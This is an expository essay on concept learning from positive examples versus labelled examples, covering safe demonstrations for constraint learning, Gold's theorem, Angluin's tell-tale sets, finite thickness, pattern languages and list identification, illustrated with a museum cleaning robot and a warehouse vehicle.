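# Learning a Rule from Positive Examples Alone or from Positive and Negative Examples

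## Positive examples, negative examples and safe demonstrations

Concept learning is the part of learning theory that studies how a learner can work out a rule from examples. A rule here is the set of permitted or valid items, and everything outside it is forbidden or invalid. Theorists also call a rule a concept, or a language when the items are sentences. A positive example is an item the learner knows is in the set, and a negative example is one the learner knows is outside it. A pupil driver's turn is a positive example if the instructor nods afterwards and a negative one if the instructor grabs the wheel.

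Many textbook learners receive both positive and negative examples, but in practice negative examples are often missing. Leslie Valiant, who proposed the theory of approximate learning in 1984, remarked that one can sensibly discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but would rather not attempt it for non-elephants. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) quotes this remark and adds a medical example, in which hospitals record the patients who have a condition, while healthy people may have no label at all. Where safety is at stake, negative examples may also be missing because collecting one may cause an accident. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) points out that data from machines that may break an unknown constraint can be difficult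 or unsafe to collect.

Engineers often record people doing the job properly and give the machine those recordings. A safe demonstration is a recorded course of behaviour in which every step is permitted, so it supplies only positive examples. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) describes the resulting problem in terms of sets. The safe set is unknown, the unsafe set is its complement, and the learner must recover the unsafe set from behaviour that never enters it.

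### Five actions and five rules

Suppose a museum buys a cleaning robot that can sweep, mop, dust, polish and bleach. The curator has a rule about which of these actions the robot may use in the galleries, and the robot has to work out the rule by watching the staff, who obey it.

Five actions allow 2⁵ = 32 conceivable rules. If the robot treats all 32 as possible, each new action it watches halves the number that fit. After it watches sweeping and dusting, eight rules remain, one for every way of permitting or forbidding mopping, polishing and bleaching. The robot has memorized two permitted actions and learned nothing about the other three.

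Now suppose its designers know something about how museums draw up such rules, and cut the possibilities to five.

| Rule | sweep | mop | dust | polish | bleach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| floor care | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| daily care | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| full care | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| anything goes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| restoration | no | no | no | yes | yes |

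These five rules are the robot's hypothesis class, the set of rules a learner considers possible before seeing data. When the robot watches someone sweep, it eliminates "restoration". The four remaining rules are its version space, the set of rules in the class that fit the examples so far. All four permit mopping, so the robot may mop, although it has never seen anyone do it. When someone dusts, the robot eliminates "floor care" too, leaving three rules.

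The closure is the set of items that every rule in the version space permits. It was {sweep, mop} after sweeping and is {sweep, mop, dust} after dusting. In symbols, for a hypothesis class H and a set S of positive examples, the version space is H_S = {h ∈ H : S ⊆ h}, and the closure is the intersection of all the rules in H_S. The true rule fits every correct example, so it is always in the version space, and the closure contains nothing that it forbids.

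That guarantee holds only if the hypothesis class contains the correct rule. If the curator allows sweeping but forbids mopping because of an old parquet floor, no rule in the table is correct, and the robot mops despite the ban.

Suppose the curator's rule is "daily care". A robot that settles on "full care" or "anything goes" overgeneralizes, meaning that its rule permits something the true rule forbids. Watching the staff for longer won't correct this, because they may sweep, mop and dust for years and every one of those actions will fit all three remaining rules. A single negative example helps, but how much depends on the example. If the curator tells the robot not to polish, that rules out both "full care" and "anything goes", leaving only the true rule. If the curator forbids only bleach, that rules out "anything goes", but the robot still doesn't know whether it may polish.

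### What each kind of example can refute

A positive example refutes exactly the rules that exclude it, and a negative example refutes exactly the rules that include it. The two kinds of example are logically symmetric, and the asymmetry arises when a learner has only one kind.

Take a guess that is too narrow, in the sense that it lies strictly inside the true rule. Some permitted item is missing from it, and the day that item turns up as a positive example, the guess is dead. Now take a guess that is too broad, so that it strictly contains the true rule. Every positive example there could ever be lies inside the guess. No quantity of them refutes it, and only a negative example can. (A guess may also err in both directions, as "restoration" does when the truth is "daily care". Either kind of example can finish it off.)

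The extreme case is a rule that permits everything. Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) observe in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* that if the hypothesis class contains this rule, it fits every positive sample but is wrong about every item outside the true rule.

People who study how children learn language have worried about this for decades. In an example from Vitányi and Chater (2017), in *Identification of Probabilities*, a child who believes that "dog" means any animal will never meet a dog that proves the belief wrong. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, describes a child who acquires all of English plus some extra sentences such as "Kicked Mary the boy", and who would have no way of noticing if nobody ever marked the extras as wrong. A survey of the mathematical theory, Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed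 Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, states the general point: a learner that sees only positive examples cannot detect an overgeneralized hypothesis. (Their definition of overgeneralization is a little stricter than the one used here. They require the guess to contain the whole true rule and more.)

The same logic helps a learner with both kinds of example search quickly. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (2020) describes a system that searches for a logic program that fits labelled examples. When a candidate program accepts a negative example, the system discards it and every more general program. When a candidate rejects a positive example, the system discards it and every more specific program. Without negative examples, only the second kind of pruning is left, so the search never rules out the most general candidates.

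Positive examples can sometimes reveal what is forbidden. If the museum robot had to choose only between "floor care" and "restoration", it could conclude from one glimpse of a broom that polishing and bleaching are off limits. Johnson makes the same point for infinite classes. If no two rules in the class share an item, the class is trivially learnable, because the first positive example identifies the rule. Learnability depends on how the rules in the class are related, not on how complicated each one is, and problems start when one rule is contained in another.

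A rule that is too broad is the more dangerous error, because a cleaning robot that follows it may bleach a tapestry, and no demonstration of good cleaning will show the robot beforehand that this is wrong. If the rule is too narrow, the robot leaves some brass unpolished, and a later demonstration may correct the mistake.

### Two running examples

Two small hypothesis classes will serve to compare the theories with one another.

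In the box class, the permitted settings of a machine form a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each quantity. For example, a warehouse vehicle's speed may have to lie between two limits and its load between two others. The permitted settings then fill a rectangle on a chart of speed against load. The learner doesn't know any of the four limits. A positive example is one permitted pair of speed and load.

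A learner can infer from a few safe demonstrations that untried settings are also safe. Suppose the vehicle makes one safe run at 1 metre per second with 300 kilograms and another at 2 metres per second with 100 kilograms. Every rectangle that contains both points also contains 2 metres per second with 300 kilograms, so the closure includes that combination although nobody has tried it. This inference is sound if the limits on speed and load are independent, but dangerous if the vehicle tips over when it is both fast and heavy, because then the true rule is not a rectangle. Even when the true rule is a rectangle, its edges are hard to find because every demonstrated setting lies on or inside them. After a safe run at 2 metres per second, the speed limit could still be 2.1 or 5.

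In the one-forbidden-action class, there are infinitely many actions, a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, and at most one is forbidden. The class contains the rule "all permitted" and, for each n, the rule "all except aₙ". For example, a software agent might have infinitely many commands, of which at most one wipes the disk.

Watching someone safely perform a₇ refutes only the rule "all except a₇". After a thousand different safe actions, the learner has ruled out a thousand rules, but infinitely many remain, including "all permitted". The closure is just the thousand actions the learner has watched, because some surviving rule forbids each of the others. A single negative example is enough to identify the rule, because only one rule forbids that action.

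Lange and colleagues discuss a closely related class, in which each rule contains every string of a's except one. No rule in that class contains another. The class used here also includes the rule that permits everything, which contains all the others. Adding this rule makes a large difference to what a learner can learn from positive examples.

### How demonstrations differ from ideal examples

Real demonstrations differ from the positive examples of learning theory in three ways. The examples in learning theory are usually single items, the source that produces them has no aim, and in the oldest theory every permitted item eventually appears.

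Each demonstration is a whole trajectory. Chou and colleagues divide the space of possible situations into cells and, in the main version of their problem, call a trajectory unsafe if it passes through at least one unsafe cell. A safe run through ten different cells therefore provides ten positive examples, and only one in 1,024 of the possible sets of unsafe cells is compatible with it. An unsafe run of the same length tells us much less. If its first and last cells are known to be safe, it shows that at least one of the eight between them is unsafe, but not which. That excludes only the sets that mark all eight as safe, one in 256 of the total. The label "this run was unsafe" is thus much weaker than a negative example in the strict sense, which identifies the unsafe item. However, an unsafe run can refute the hypothesis that every cell is safe, which no safe run can do.

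This arithmetic assumes that the safety of a step does not depend on the steps before it. But using bleach on a tiled floor, for example, may be harmless unless the floor has just been cleaned with ammonia. When order matters, the rule has to classify whole sequences as permitted or forbidden, so a ten-step demonstration counts as only one positive example.

People also choose their demonstrations for a purpose. A driver who wants to get from the dock to the shelf takes a short route, so if the driver takes a long one, something was probably in the way. Chou and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to infer constraints. They assume that the demonstrator minimizes a known cost, so any lower-cost trajectory that satisfies the known constraints must violate the unknown one. In a small test on a five-by-five grid, there were 2²⁵ possible unsafe sets, or roughly 33.6 million. Four safe demonstrations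 reduced these to 256, and the unsafe trajectories inferred from the same demonstrations reduced them to 3. This extra evidence comes entirely from the assumption about the demonstrator's motives. When cost is path length, a straight path provides none, because no shorter route exists. An action can also be absent from the demonstrations simply because it was of no use for the task.

Lastly, demonstrations rarely cover everything permitted. The four demonstrations on the grid passed through 17 of the 25 cells and left eight untouched, which is why 2⁸, or 256, sets survived. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) calls constraint learning "by definition ill-posed" because many sets of constraints describe the same expert trajectories. A learner that forbids whatever it has not seen will be far too cautious. *Learning to maintain safety through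 expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to look for the smallest set of constraints that makes the demonstrations likely. But fewer constraints mean a broader rule, and positive examples cannot correct a rule that is too broad. The remedy depends heavily on the demonstrator having had a reason to use the forbidden shortcut if it had been allowed.

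### What "learnable" can mean

Theorists apply "learnable" only to hypothesis classes, not to single rules. As Johnson notes, a single rule is trivial to learn, because a learner that always guesses it is always right.

A class of rules can be learnable in one sense but not in another. In the first sense, the learner may change its guess many times, but after some point it holds the correct rule for good, possibly without ever knowing that it does. In the second, the learner finds, with high probability and from a bounded number of random examples, a rule that makes few errors. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, in *Language Generation in the Limit*, use a third sense, in which the learner must produce new valid items but need not name the rule. The museum robot would have to know the curator's rule exactly under the first, could make a rare mistake under the second, and would only have to always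 find something permitted to do under the third.

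## Gold's theorem on identification from positive examples

In 1967, E. Mark Gold gave the first precise account of which classes of rules are learnable. He described learning as a game that never ends. Someone chooses a rule from a hypothesis class that the learner knows in advance. At each step, the learner receives one piece of information about the rule and guesses which rule it is. The learner identifies the rule in the limit if, from some step onwards, it always makes the same correct guess. A class is identifiable if a single learner can do this for every rule in it.

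Shafer's lecture notes *Language Identification in the Limit* (2021), named after Gold's paper, give a sample game with sets of whole numbers. The teacher reveals that 6 is in the set, and the learner guesses {6}. After 18, the learner guesses the multiples of 6, and it keeps that guess after 60. The next example, 14, is not a multiple of 6, so the learner switches to the even numbers, which also fit the example after that, 1002. The teacher never says whether a guess is right. If the set is the even numbers, the learner has already succeeded, but it can't know this, because the next number could be 7.

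Gold compared learning from a text with learning from an informant. A text is an infinite sequence that lists every positive example at least once and nothing else, in any order and with any number of repetitions. An informant lists every item and correctly labels it as permitted or forbidden. According to Gold's abstract, reprinted in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, an informant is enough to learn the context-sensitive languages, a very broad family. A text is not enough even for the regular languages, a much smaller subfamily that machines with a fixed amount of memory can recognize.

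### Why an informant is enough

Suppose the class of rules is countable, meaning that its rules can be listed as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. After each labelled example, the learner guesses the first rule on the list that fits all the examples so far.

If the true rule is h₁₀ and the nine rules before it all differ from it, each of those nine mislabels at least one item. The informant will eventually present that item with its correct label, which refutes the mistaken rule. Once all nine are refuted, the learner guesses h₁₀ and keeps that guess, because every correct example is consistent with it.

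A computer can follow this method only if it can work out whether each rule on the list includes each item. Gold required learners to be computable. Johnson explains in an appendix that an informant then suffices for the primitive recursive languages (roughly, those a program can check using loops whose length is set in advance), but not for the class of all languages that a program can check. So the result covers every countable class only if the learner need not be computable. If it must be, the class needs a computable list.

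With a text, the same method can fail at the first rule on the list. If the museum robot's list starts with "anything goes", no positive example refutes that rule, so the robot never reaches the other four. Putting narrower rules first solves the problem for five rules. But in an infinite class, a broad rule may contain infinitely many narrower ones, and no position on a numbered list comes after all of them.

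### Gold's proof

Some infinite classes are still identifiable from a text. One is the class of all finite sets. The learner guesses the set of items it has seen so far, and once every member of the true set has appeared, the guess is correct and no longer changes. Gold proved that adding a single infinite set to this class makes it unidentifiable from a text.

In the proof, an adversary chooses the order of the examples. The infinite set is called L, its members are x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and the learner is arbitrary.

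1. The adversary shows x₁ over and over until the learner guesses {x₁}.
2. The adversary then shows x₂ over and over until the learner guesses {x₁, x₂}.
3. Next comes x₃, until the learner guesses {x₁, x₂, x₃}, and the adversary carries on in this way for ever.

If the learner never guesses the finite set at some stage, say {x₁, …, x₅} at the fifth, the adversary keeps repeating x₅. The sequence is then a text for that set, which the learner has failed to identify. If the learner does guess the finite set at every stage, every member of L eventually appears, so the sequence is a text for L. But the learner has then changed its guess at every stage and never settles, so it fails on L. In either case, the class contains a rule that this learner fails to identify from at least one text.

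Johnson points out that the adversary is only a way of showing that, for each learner, there is a sequence of examples on which it fails. The argument doesn't require anyone to know what the learner is thinking.

Shafer gives a shorter proof that starts from L. If a learner can identify L, then some finite run of examples from L must fix its guess on L, so that no further example from L will change it. The examples in that run form a finite set, which is also a rule in the class. If that set is the true rule, a learner that has seen the run will keep guessing L, which is too broad.

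Johnson's version of the theorem requires only that the class contain an infinite sequence of rules, each strictly contained in the next, and a rule that is the union of them all. The class doesn't need to contain every finite set.

### Boxes and forbidden actions

Suppose the warehouse vehicle records speed and load in whole units from zero upwards, and its four limits are also whole numbers. The learner guesses the smallest box that contains all the settings it has seen. Because the true box is finite, a text eventually includes a setting at each of the four limits. From then on, the learner's guess is the true box and never changes. The class of finite boxes is therefore identifiable from a text.

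If we add one rule, "no limits", which permits every speed with every load, the enlarged class is not identifiable. The adversary shows all the settings with speed and load between 0 and 1 until the learner guesses that box, then all those between 0 and 2, and so on. Each box contains the previous one, and together they cover every setting that "no limits" permits.

Labels make this problem easy to solve. The learner guesses "no limits" until it sees a negative example, and from then on guesses the smallest box around the positive ones. Any negative example will do, even one far from the true limits, because the learner only needs to know that limits exist.

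The one-forbidden-action class behaves in much the same way, although the ladder argument doesn't apply to it. The class is identifiable if it excludes the rule "all permitted". The learner guesses that the forbidden action is the lowest-numbered one it has not yet seen. If the forbidden action is a₇, the guess settles on a₇ once a₁ to a₆ have all appeared, as they eventually will, because a₇ never appears.

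Shafer sets an exercise to prove that no learner can identify every rule in the class once "all permitted" is added. An adversary withholds a₁ and shows a₂, a₃, a₄, … until the learner guesses "all except a₁". If the learner never makes that guess, it fails on that rule. If it does, the adversary shows a₁, withholds the lowest-numbered action not yet shown, and waits for the learner to guess "all except" that action. If this continues forever, every action eventually appears, so the true rule is "all permitted", but the learner has changed its guess infinitely often.

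With an informant, the learner guesses "all permitted" until it sees an action labeled "forbidden", and then names that action, so it changes its guess at most once.

Linguists know another form of this problem. *Learnability and Feedback* (Gordon, 1990) compares English with a language that is identical except that it lacks the sentence "The antelope eats radishes". A learner who gets only positive examples can't tell the two apart until somebody says that sentence, and there is another such language for every other sentence of English.

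### What the theorem assumes

Gold's theorem applies to every learner, including those with biases or perfect memories. Johnson corrects several writers who thought it applied only to one especially naive learner. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, for instance, suggested that a child could predict what adults will say and treat a failed prediction as negative evidence. Such a child still turns a sequence of sentences into guesses, so the theorem applies to that child too.

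Gold's negative result depends on his assumptions about the examples and about what counts as success. The learner must succeed on every possible text, whatever the order of its examples. Clark (2002), in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, considers this requirement too restrictive and attributes the negative result to it. One of Gold's own theorems shows how much the requirement matters. If a primitive recursive program must produce the text, and the learner may answer with a program that lists the language, then every language that any program can list becomes identifiable. The learner can go through the possible text-producing programs in order and keep the first whose output matches the sequence so far. Each program determines exactly which example comes next, so a positive example can rule it out, however broad its language is.

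Gold's model also doesn't include probability. Shafer imagines Alice watching Bob choose his lunch from pasta, soup and salad. If Bob has had pasta and soup many times and never salad, Alice will reasonably stop expecting salad. In Gold's model, she can infer no more from a million lunches without salad than from two. Theories that assume random examples can take the number of lunches into account.

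The learner succeeds only by finding exactly the right rule, so a guess that is wrong about one sentence in a billion counts as a failure. The learner also cannot ask questions; Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that the model deliberately excludes asking whether a given string belongs to the language.

The model is too lenient in one respect, because it sets no deadline. Johnson shows that if the learner had to be right after some fixed number of examples, it could not reliably learn even a class of two overlapping languages, since all those examples might come from the overlap. The lack of a deadline is a serious gap for a machine that acts while it learns, because a learner that can identify every rule in its class may still hold dangerously broad guesses for years before settling on the right one.

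### Innate grammar and the correction of children

Many cognitive scientists have used Gold's theorem to argue that part of grammar is innate. They reason that because children learn their language without negative evidence, and an unrestricted class of languages cannot be learned from positive examples alone, something inborn must restrict the languages a child considers.

Johnson objects that "learnable" changes its meaning partway through the argument. He calls a class "acquirable" if almost any normal child, in almost any normal surroundings, would pick up one of its languages (or something close enough) between the ages of one and five. Human languages are obviously acquirable, but Gold's theorem is about identifiability, and nobody has shown that human languages are identifiable from every conceivable text. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's, which implies that no calculator can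 compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that hasn't mattered to people who make calculators.

Gordon illustrates this gap with an example from Steven Pinker. The Boston telephone directory is a finite language, so it belongs to a class that is identifiable from a text, yet hardly anyone could learn it. The set of all possible directory entries is infinite and belongs to an unidentifiable class, but anyone who has used a directory knows it.

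*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes how the fluency of language models has led linguists to reconsider claims that language is unlearnable in principle. The models weaken the argument from Gold's theorem that grammar is innate, but they don't contradict the theorem itself, since they don't have to identify the exact set of English sentences or succeed on every ordering of their training data.

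The other premise, that children receive no negative evidence, is also disputed. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported in 1970 that parents rarely correct grammar explicitly. In 1988 John Bohannon and Laura Stanowicz replied that adults give plenty of feedback indirectly, by recasting or expanding what a child says. According to Gordon's account of their data, adults responded in some such way to about 34% of children's syntactic errors, and 70% of the recasts and expansions followed ungrammatical sentences.

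Gordon answers that such feedback is nothing like an informant. If 70% of the recasts follow errors, the other 30% follow correct sentences. A learner in Gold's model that treated every recast as a negative label would reject sentences that belong to the language, so it would never guess the right language and would do worse than a learner with no feedback. Gordon allows that a learner might cope by pooling feedback statistically over sentence types, but it would then have to know which sentences are of the same type. He also cites Shirley Brice Heath's study of Trackton, a community in the Carolinas where small children learned to talk even though adults seldom spoke directly to them.

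More recent work has not settled the matter. Nikolaus, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Annotation of Grammaticality in Child-Caregiver Conversations*, call the findings on correction mixed and attribute this partly to small samples. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, ran an experiment that would be unethical to run on children. They trained small language models on speech addressed to children, then rewarded the models in ways that imitated different kinds of parental response.

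In models trained on a million words, rewards based on whether parents reuse the child's sentence structure raised the estimated probability of a grammatical sentence by 7.7 percentage points. Rewards based on requests for clarification, such as "huh?", raised it by 5 points. Rewards for the kind of sentence that keeps a parent on topic lowered it by 9.2 points, possibly because parents also stay on topic when they rephrase a child's mistake. None of the rewards reliably helped the models prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. So noisy feedback can improve what a learner says, but these results give little sign that it teaches the learner which sentences are ungrammatical.

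### Safe demonstrations and the rule that permits everything

In both running examples, a learner can in principle find the restriction from safe behaviour alone, as long as the designers are certain that the vehicle has limits or that exactly one command is forbidden. If they also allow for the most permissive rule, under which nothing is forbidden, no learner is guaranteed to get every case right. Engineers may well want to include that rule, since they often don't know whether a restriction exists.

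A class can be identifiable even if it contains the permissive rule "anything goes", as the museum robot's class does. Every finite class is identifiable too. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which Dana Angluin published in 1980. The learner sorts the rules so that each comes before any broader rule that contains it, then guesses the first one that fits the examples. Angluin also found the exact condition under which a class is identifiable.

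A real vehicle has a top speed and a maximum load, so "no limits" is the largest of finitely many boxes, and the smallest-box learner can identify it. But the learner has to see the vehicle at top speed, and at full load, before it concludes that both are permitted. A text must include those runs, but in practice warehouse staff may never need to drive that fast.

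## Tell-tale sets and the classes that positive examples can identify

Gold's theorem shows that one broad rule can make a class unidentifiable, but not which classes are identifiable. Dana Angluin answered that question in 1980 with a condition on each rule in the class. A tell-tale set for a rule is a finite set of its positive examples that no strictly smaller rule in the class contains. In symbols, T is a tell-tale set for L in the class H if T is finite, T ⊆ L, and no L′ in H satisfies T ⊆ L′ ⊊ L.

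According to Angluin's theorem, a countable class of rules is identifiable in the limit from positive examples if and only if every rule in it has a tell-tale set. This version of the theorem also allows learners that no computer could run. If the learner must be a computer program, the class has to meet a stronger condition. Researchers still build on the theorem. For example, *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to detecting false outputs.

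In the museum robot's class, dusting alone is a tell-tale set for "daily care", because the only stricter rule, "floor care", forbids dusting. "Anything goes" needs two actions, such as sweeping and bleaching, because "restoration" also permits bleaching. A tell-tale set only has to exclude the rules stricter than its own, since later positive examples can correct any other mistake. Dusting is therefore enough for "daily care", even though three of the five rules permit it.

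### Why every rule in an identifiable class has a tell-tale set

Shafer's short proof of Gold's theorem uses the same idea for one kind of class. Suppose a learner identifies every rule in a class, and let L be one of those rules.

1. Some finite run of examples from L leaves the learner with a guess that no further example from L can change. Otherwise an adversary could show one member of L, then examples from L that make the learner change its guess, then the next member, then examples that force another change, and so on. Every member of L would eventually appear, but the learner would never settle.
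2. The guess that no longer changes must be L, because the run is the start of a text for L and the learner succeeds on every such text.
3. Let T be the set of examples in the run. If a strictly smaller rule L′ contained T, a text for L′ could start with the same run, and the learner would go on guessing L for ever. But the learner identifies L′ too, so no such rule exists, and T is a tell-tale set for L.

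Theorists call the run in step 1 a locking sequence. It may differ from one learner to another. By contrast, *The tolerant learning hierarchy for c.e. sets* (2026) describes a tell-tale set as a finite certificate "attached to the target itself".

### Why tell-tale sets are enough

Conversely, suppose the rules form a list h₁, h₂, h₃, … and each has a tell-tale set. After each example, the learner guesses the first rule on the list that permits every example so far and whose whole tell-tale set has appeared.

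Let h₁₀ be the true rule, and suppose it differs from the nine before it. Its tell-tale set eventually appears, and from then on h₁₀ always meets both conditions. If an earlier rule forbids something that h₁₀ permits, that item eventually appears and eliminates the rule. If an earlier rule permits everything in h₁₀ and more, the broader rule's tell-tale set must include an item that h₁₀ forbids, since otherwise h₁₀ would be a strictly smaller rule containing that set. The forbidden item never appears, so the learner never guesses the broader rule. Once the other earlier rules have been eliminated, the learner guesses h₁₀ and keeps that guess.

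This solves the problem of the museum robot whose list starts with "anything goes". The robot can leave that rule at the top because it won't guess the rule until it has seen both sweeping and bleaching.

### Boxes, forbidden actions and multiples

Suppose the warehouse vehicle may travel at 1 to 4 metres per second carrying 0 to 300 kilograms, in whole units. The slowest run with no load and the fastest run with a full load form a tell-tale set, because any box that contains both also contains every combination of speed and load between them. The other two corners of the rectangle, the slowest run with a full load and the fastest with no load, work as well. Two opposite corners are enough no matter how many quantities have limits.

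The rule "no limits" has no tell-tale set. Any finite set of settings has a highest speed and a heaviest load, so the set fits inside a finite box, which is a strictly smaller rule.

The rule "all permitted" has no tell-tale set either. Any finite set of actions leaves out some action aₙ, and the strictly smaller rule "all except aₙ" permits every action in the set. The other rules in the forbidden-action class have trivial tell-tale sets. For "all except a₇", any single permitted action is a tell-tale set, because the class contains no strictly smaller rule.

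Watching a₁ counts as a tell-tale for a rule about a₇, which may seem odd. Lange and colleagues define a stronger notion, the characteristic set. It is a finite set of a rule's examples, and every rule in the class that contains this set also contains the whole rule. Two opposite corners are a characteristic set for a box because their closure is the entire box. Once the learner has seen them, it can be certain that every setting in the box is permitted. "All except a₇" has no characteristic set, because after any finite number of demonstrations some other rule that fits them forbids an action that "all except a₇" permits. A learner can therefore settle on the right rule but never have grounds to be sure about an untried action.

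A third class consists of the positive multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. The number 6 alone is a tell-tale set for the multiples of 6, because the only rules that contain it are the multiples of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and none of these is strictly smaller than the multiples of 6. The class is identifiable even though one of its rules, the multiples of 1, permits every positive whole number. The numbers 2 and 3 together are a tell-tale set for that rule. A permissive rule prevents identification only when every finite set of its examples also fits a stricter rule in the class.

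### When a program has to find the tell-tale sets

The learner in the proof looks up tell-tale sets, so a computer can do the same only if it can find them. Suppose a program can check whether any given rule on the list permits any given item. Angluin showed that a computable learner can then identify the class if and only if a single program can list a tell-tale set for each rule, given the rule's number.

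The program need not indicate when it has finished a list. The learner runs it a little longer after each example and guesses the first rule that fits the examples and whose tell-tale set, as far as the program has listed it, has appeared. It may guess too broad a rule while a list is incomplete, but each list is finite, so the mistake is temporary. (If the program does announce the end of each list, the learner can avoid overgeneralizing altogether.)

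If a class has a computable learner, it also has such a program, because the program can be built from the learner. The program starts with any example from L and searches for a run of further examples from L that changes the learner's guess. When the search succeeds, the program adds that run to the sequence, along with the next member of L, and searches again. If this went on forever, the sequence would be a text for L on which the learner never settled. But the learner must settle on every text for L, so the sequence eventually stops growing, and the examples in it form a tell-tale set.

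Jain, Stephan and Ye, in *Learning from Streams*, construct a family of rules for which tell-tale sets exist but no program can list them. Leaving out some additional sets that don't affect the argument, the family has two rules for each computer program e:

- A broad rule permits every even number from 2e upwards.
- A narrow rule permits only the first m + 2 of those numbers, where m is how many different outputs the program ever prints. If it prints infinitely many, the two rules are the same.

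A tell-tale set for the broad rule needs 2e, which excludes the rules for higher-numbered programs, and, if the narrow rule has an end, a number beyond it. Such a set always exists, but no program can list one for every e. Adding a higher number each time program e prints something new fails when e never stops printing, because the list never ends and a tell-tale set must be finite. Every other method also fails for some e, because no program, even one allowed to revise its answer finitely many times, can work out in general whether another will print new outputs for ever.

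In such cases a computable learner can still achieve a weaker goal, in which its guesses are all correct after some point but may keep switching between different descriptions of the same rule. *The Synthesis of Language Learners* (1999) shows that the mere existence of tell-tale sets is necessary and sufficient for this. The switching would not matter to a robot that only needs to know which actions are permitted. But Lange and colleagues show that if the class is not identifiable in Gold's sense, no learner can achieve the weaker goal with descriptions that a single program can check for any item. The learner may have to describe its rule by a program that lists the permitted actions one by one. A robot that waits for a forbidden action to appear on the list will wait forever without finding out that the action is forbidden.

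Many practical classes avoid these difficulties. If a program can test whether one rule contains another, as it easily can for boxes, it doesn't need a list of tell-tale sets. After n examples, it can look at the first n rules and guess the first one that fits the examples and doesn't strictly contain another of those rules that also fits. This method works whenever every rule in the class has a tell-tale set.

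### Finite thickness and pattern languages

Checking every rule for a tell-tale set can be laborious. Angluin also gave a simpler condition, finite thickness, which requires that each item belong to only finitely many rules in the class. A tell-tale set for a rule L is then easy to construct. It consists of any one item in L and, for each strictly smaller rule containing that item, an item of L that the smaller rule lacks. The set is finite because only finitely many rules contain the first item.

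The class of multiples has finite thickness, because a positive number has finitely many divisors and belongs to one rule for each of them. A class can also be identifiable from positive examples without finite thickness. The class of finite boxes is identifiable, even though each setting lies in infinitely many boxes.

Lange and colleagues report that if a class has finite thickness, the unions of up to k of its rules are also identifiable, for any fixed k. Suppose a software agent either has exactly one permitted command or is unrestricted. Each command belongs to only two rules, so the class has finite thickness, and any two different commands are a tell-tale set for "all permitted". If the agent may instead have up to k permitted commands or be unrestricted, a tell-tale set for "all permitted" needs k + 1 different commands. But if there is no cap on k, the class contains every finite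 set and an infinite one, so it is unidentifiable by Gold's theorem.

Pattern languages, which Angluin introduced, are a much richer class with finite thickness. A pattern is a string of fixed symbols and variables, and its language is the set of strings made by replacing each variable with a non-empty string, using the same replacement each time the variable appears. The pattern 0x1x yields 0010 if x is 0 and 0111 if x is 1, but it can't yield 011101, because the two copies of x would have to be 11 and 01. Replacements never make a pattern shorter, so a string of length n can come only from patterns of length n or less, and there are finitely many of those, apart from differences in variable names.

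The shortest strings in the language reveal the pattern. In 0010 and 0111, the first and third symbols are the same in both strings, while the second and fourth change together. Jain and colleagues describe a learner that relies on this by guessing the most specific pattern that fits the strings it has seen.

If variables may also be replaced by the empty string, finite thickness fails, because a very long pattern can produce a very short string. Mousawi and Zilles (2026), in *Learning Erasing Equal-Length Relational Pattern Languages in the Limit from Positive Data*, note that the class is then unidentifiable for alphabets of two, three or four letters. They study a variant in which the replacements for a repeated variable need only be the same length. The variant class was known to be identifiable for alphabets of three or more letters, and they prove that it is not identifiable for two.

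Their proof uses a rule with no tell-tale set. It permits strings made up of a first part, then aa, then a middle part, then b, then anything. The middle part must be at least as long as the first, and the difference must be even. An infinite series of stricter rules also caps the middle part at 1, 3, 5, … times the length of the first. A cut with an empty first part and a non-empty middle violates every cap, but with only two letters, the same string can always be cut another way that satisfies one. For example, aaabb can be cut as aa, ab, b, or as a, aa, b, b, which even the strictest cap allows. So every permitted string satisfies some rule in the series, and the strings in any finite set all satisfy a single one. A third letter would break the argument, because aaccb can be cut in only one way and violates every cap.

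### Guessing with a short list

In *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025) let the learner output a list of k guesses after each example. The learner succeeds if, from some step onwards, its list always includes the correct rule.

Two guesses are enough for the forbidden-action class. The learner always lists "all permitted" and adds "all except" the lowest-numbered action it has not yet seen, which works when exactly one action is forbidden. The same approach works for boxes, where the two guesses are "no limits" and the smallest box around the examples.

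Charikar and colleagues prove that a list of k guesses suffices exactly when the class is a union of k classes that are each identifiable with one guess. Given such a union, k learners can run side by side, one for each class. For the converse, they extend Angluin's condition to several levels. With two guesses, each rule needs a finite set of examples such that every strictly smaller rule containing that set has an ordinary tell-tale set. "All permitted" meets this condition because every "all except aₙ" has a tell-tale set. Like the basic form of Angluin's theorem, the result does not require the learner to be computable.

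If up to two actions may be forbidden, three guesses are enough, one for each possible number of forbidden actions. Two are too few:

1. The adversary shows actions until the list includes "all permitted".
2. It withholds an action not yet shown until the list includes "all except" that action.
3. It withholds a second action as well, until the list includes "all except" those two.

If the learner never lists the rule that the adversary is waiting for, it fails on that rule. Otherwise, since the list has only two places, at least one of the two broader rules is missing by the end of step 3. The adversary then resumes showing the examples of a missing rule and repeats the procedure. This produces a text for a rule that is missing from the list infinitely often. In general, the list needs k + 1 guesses when up to k actions may be forbidden, and no fixed length is enough when any finite number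 may be forbidden.

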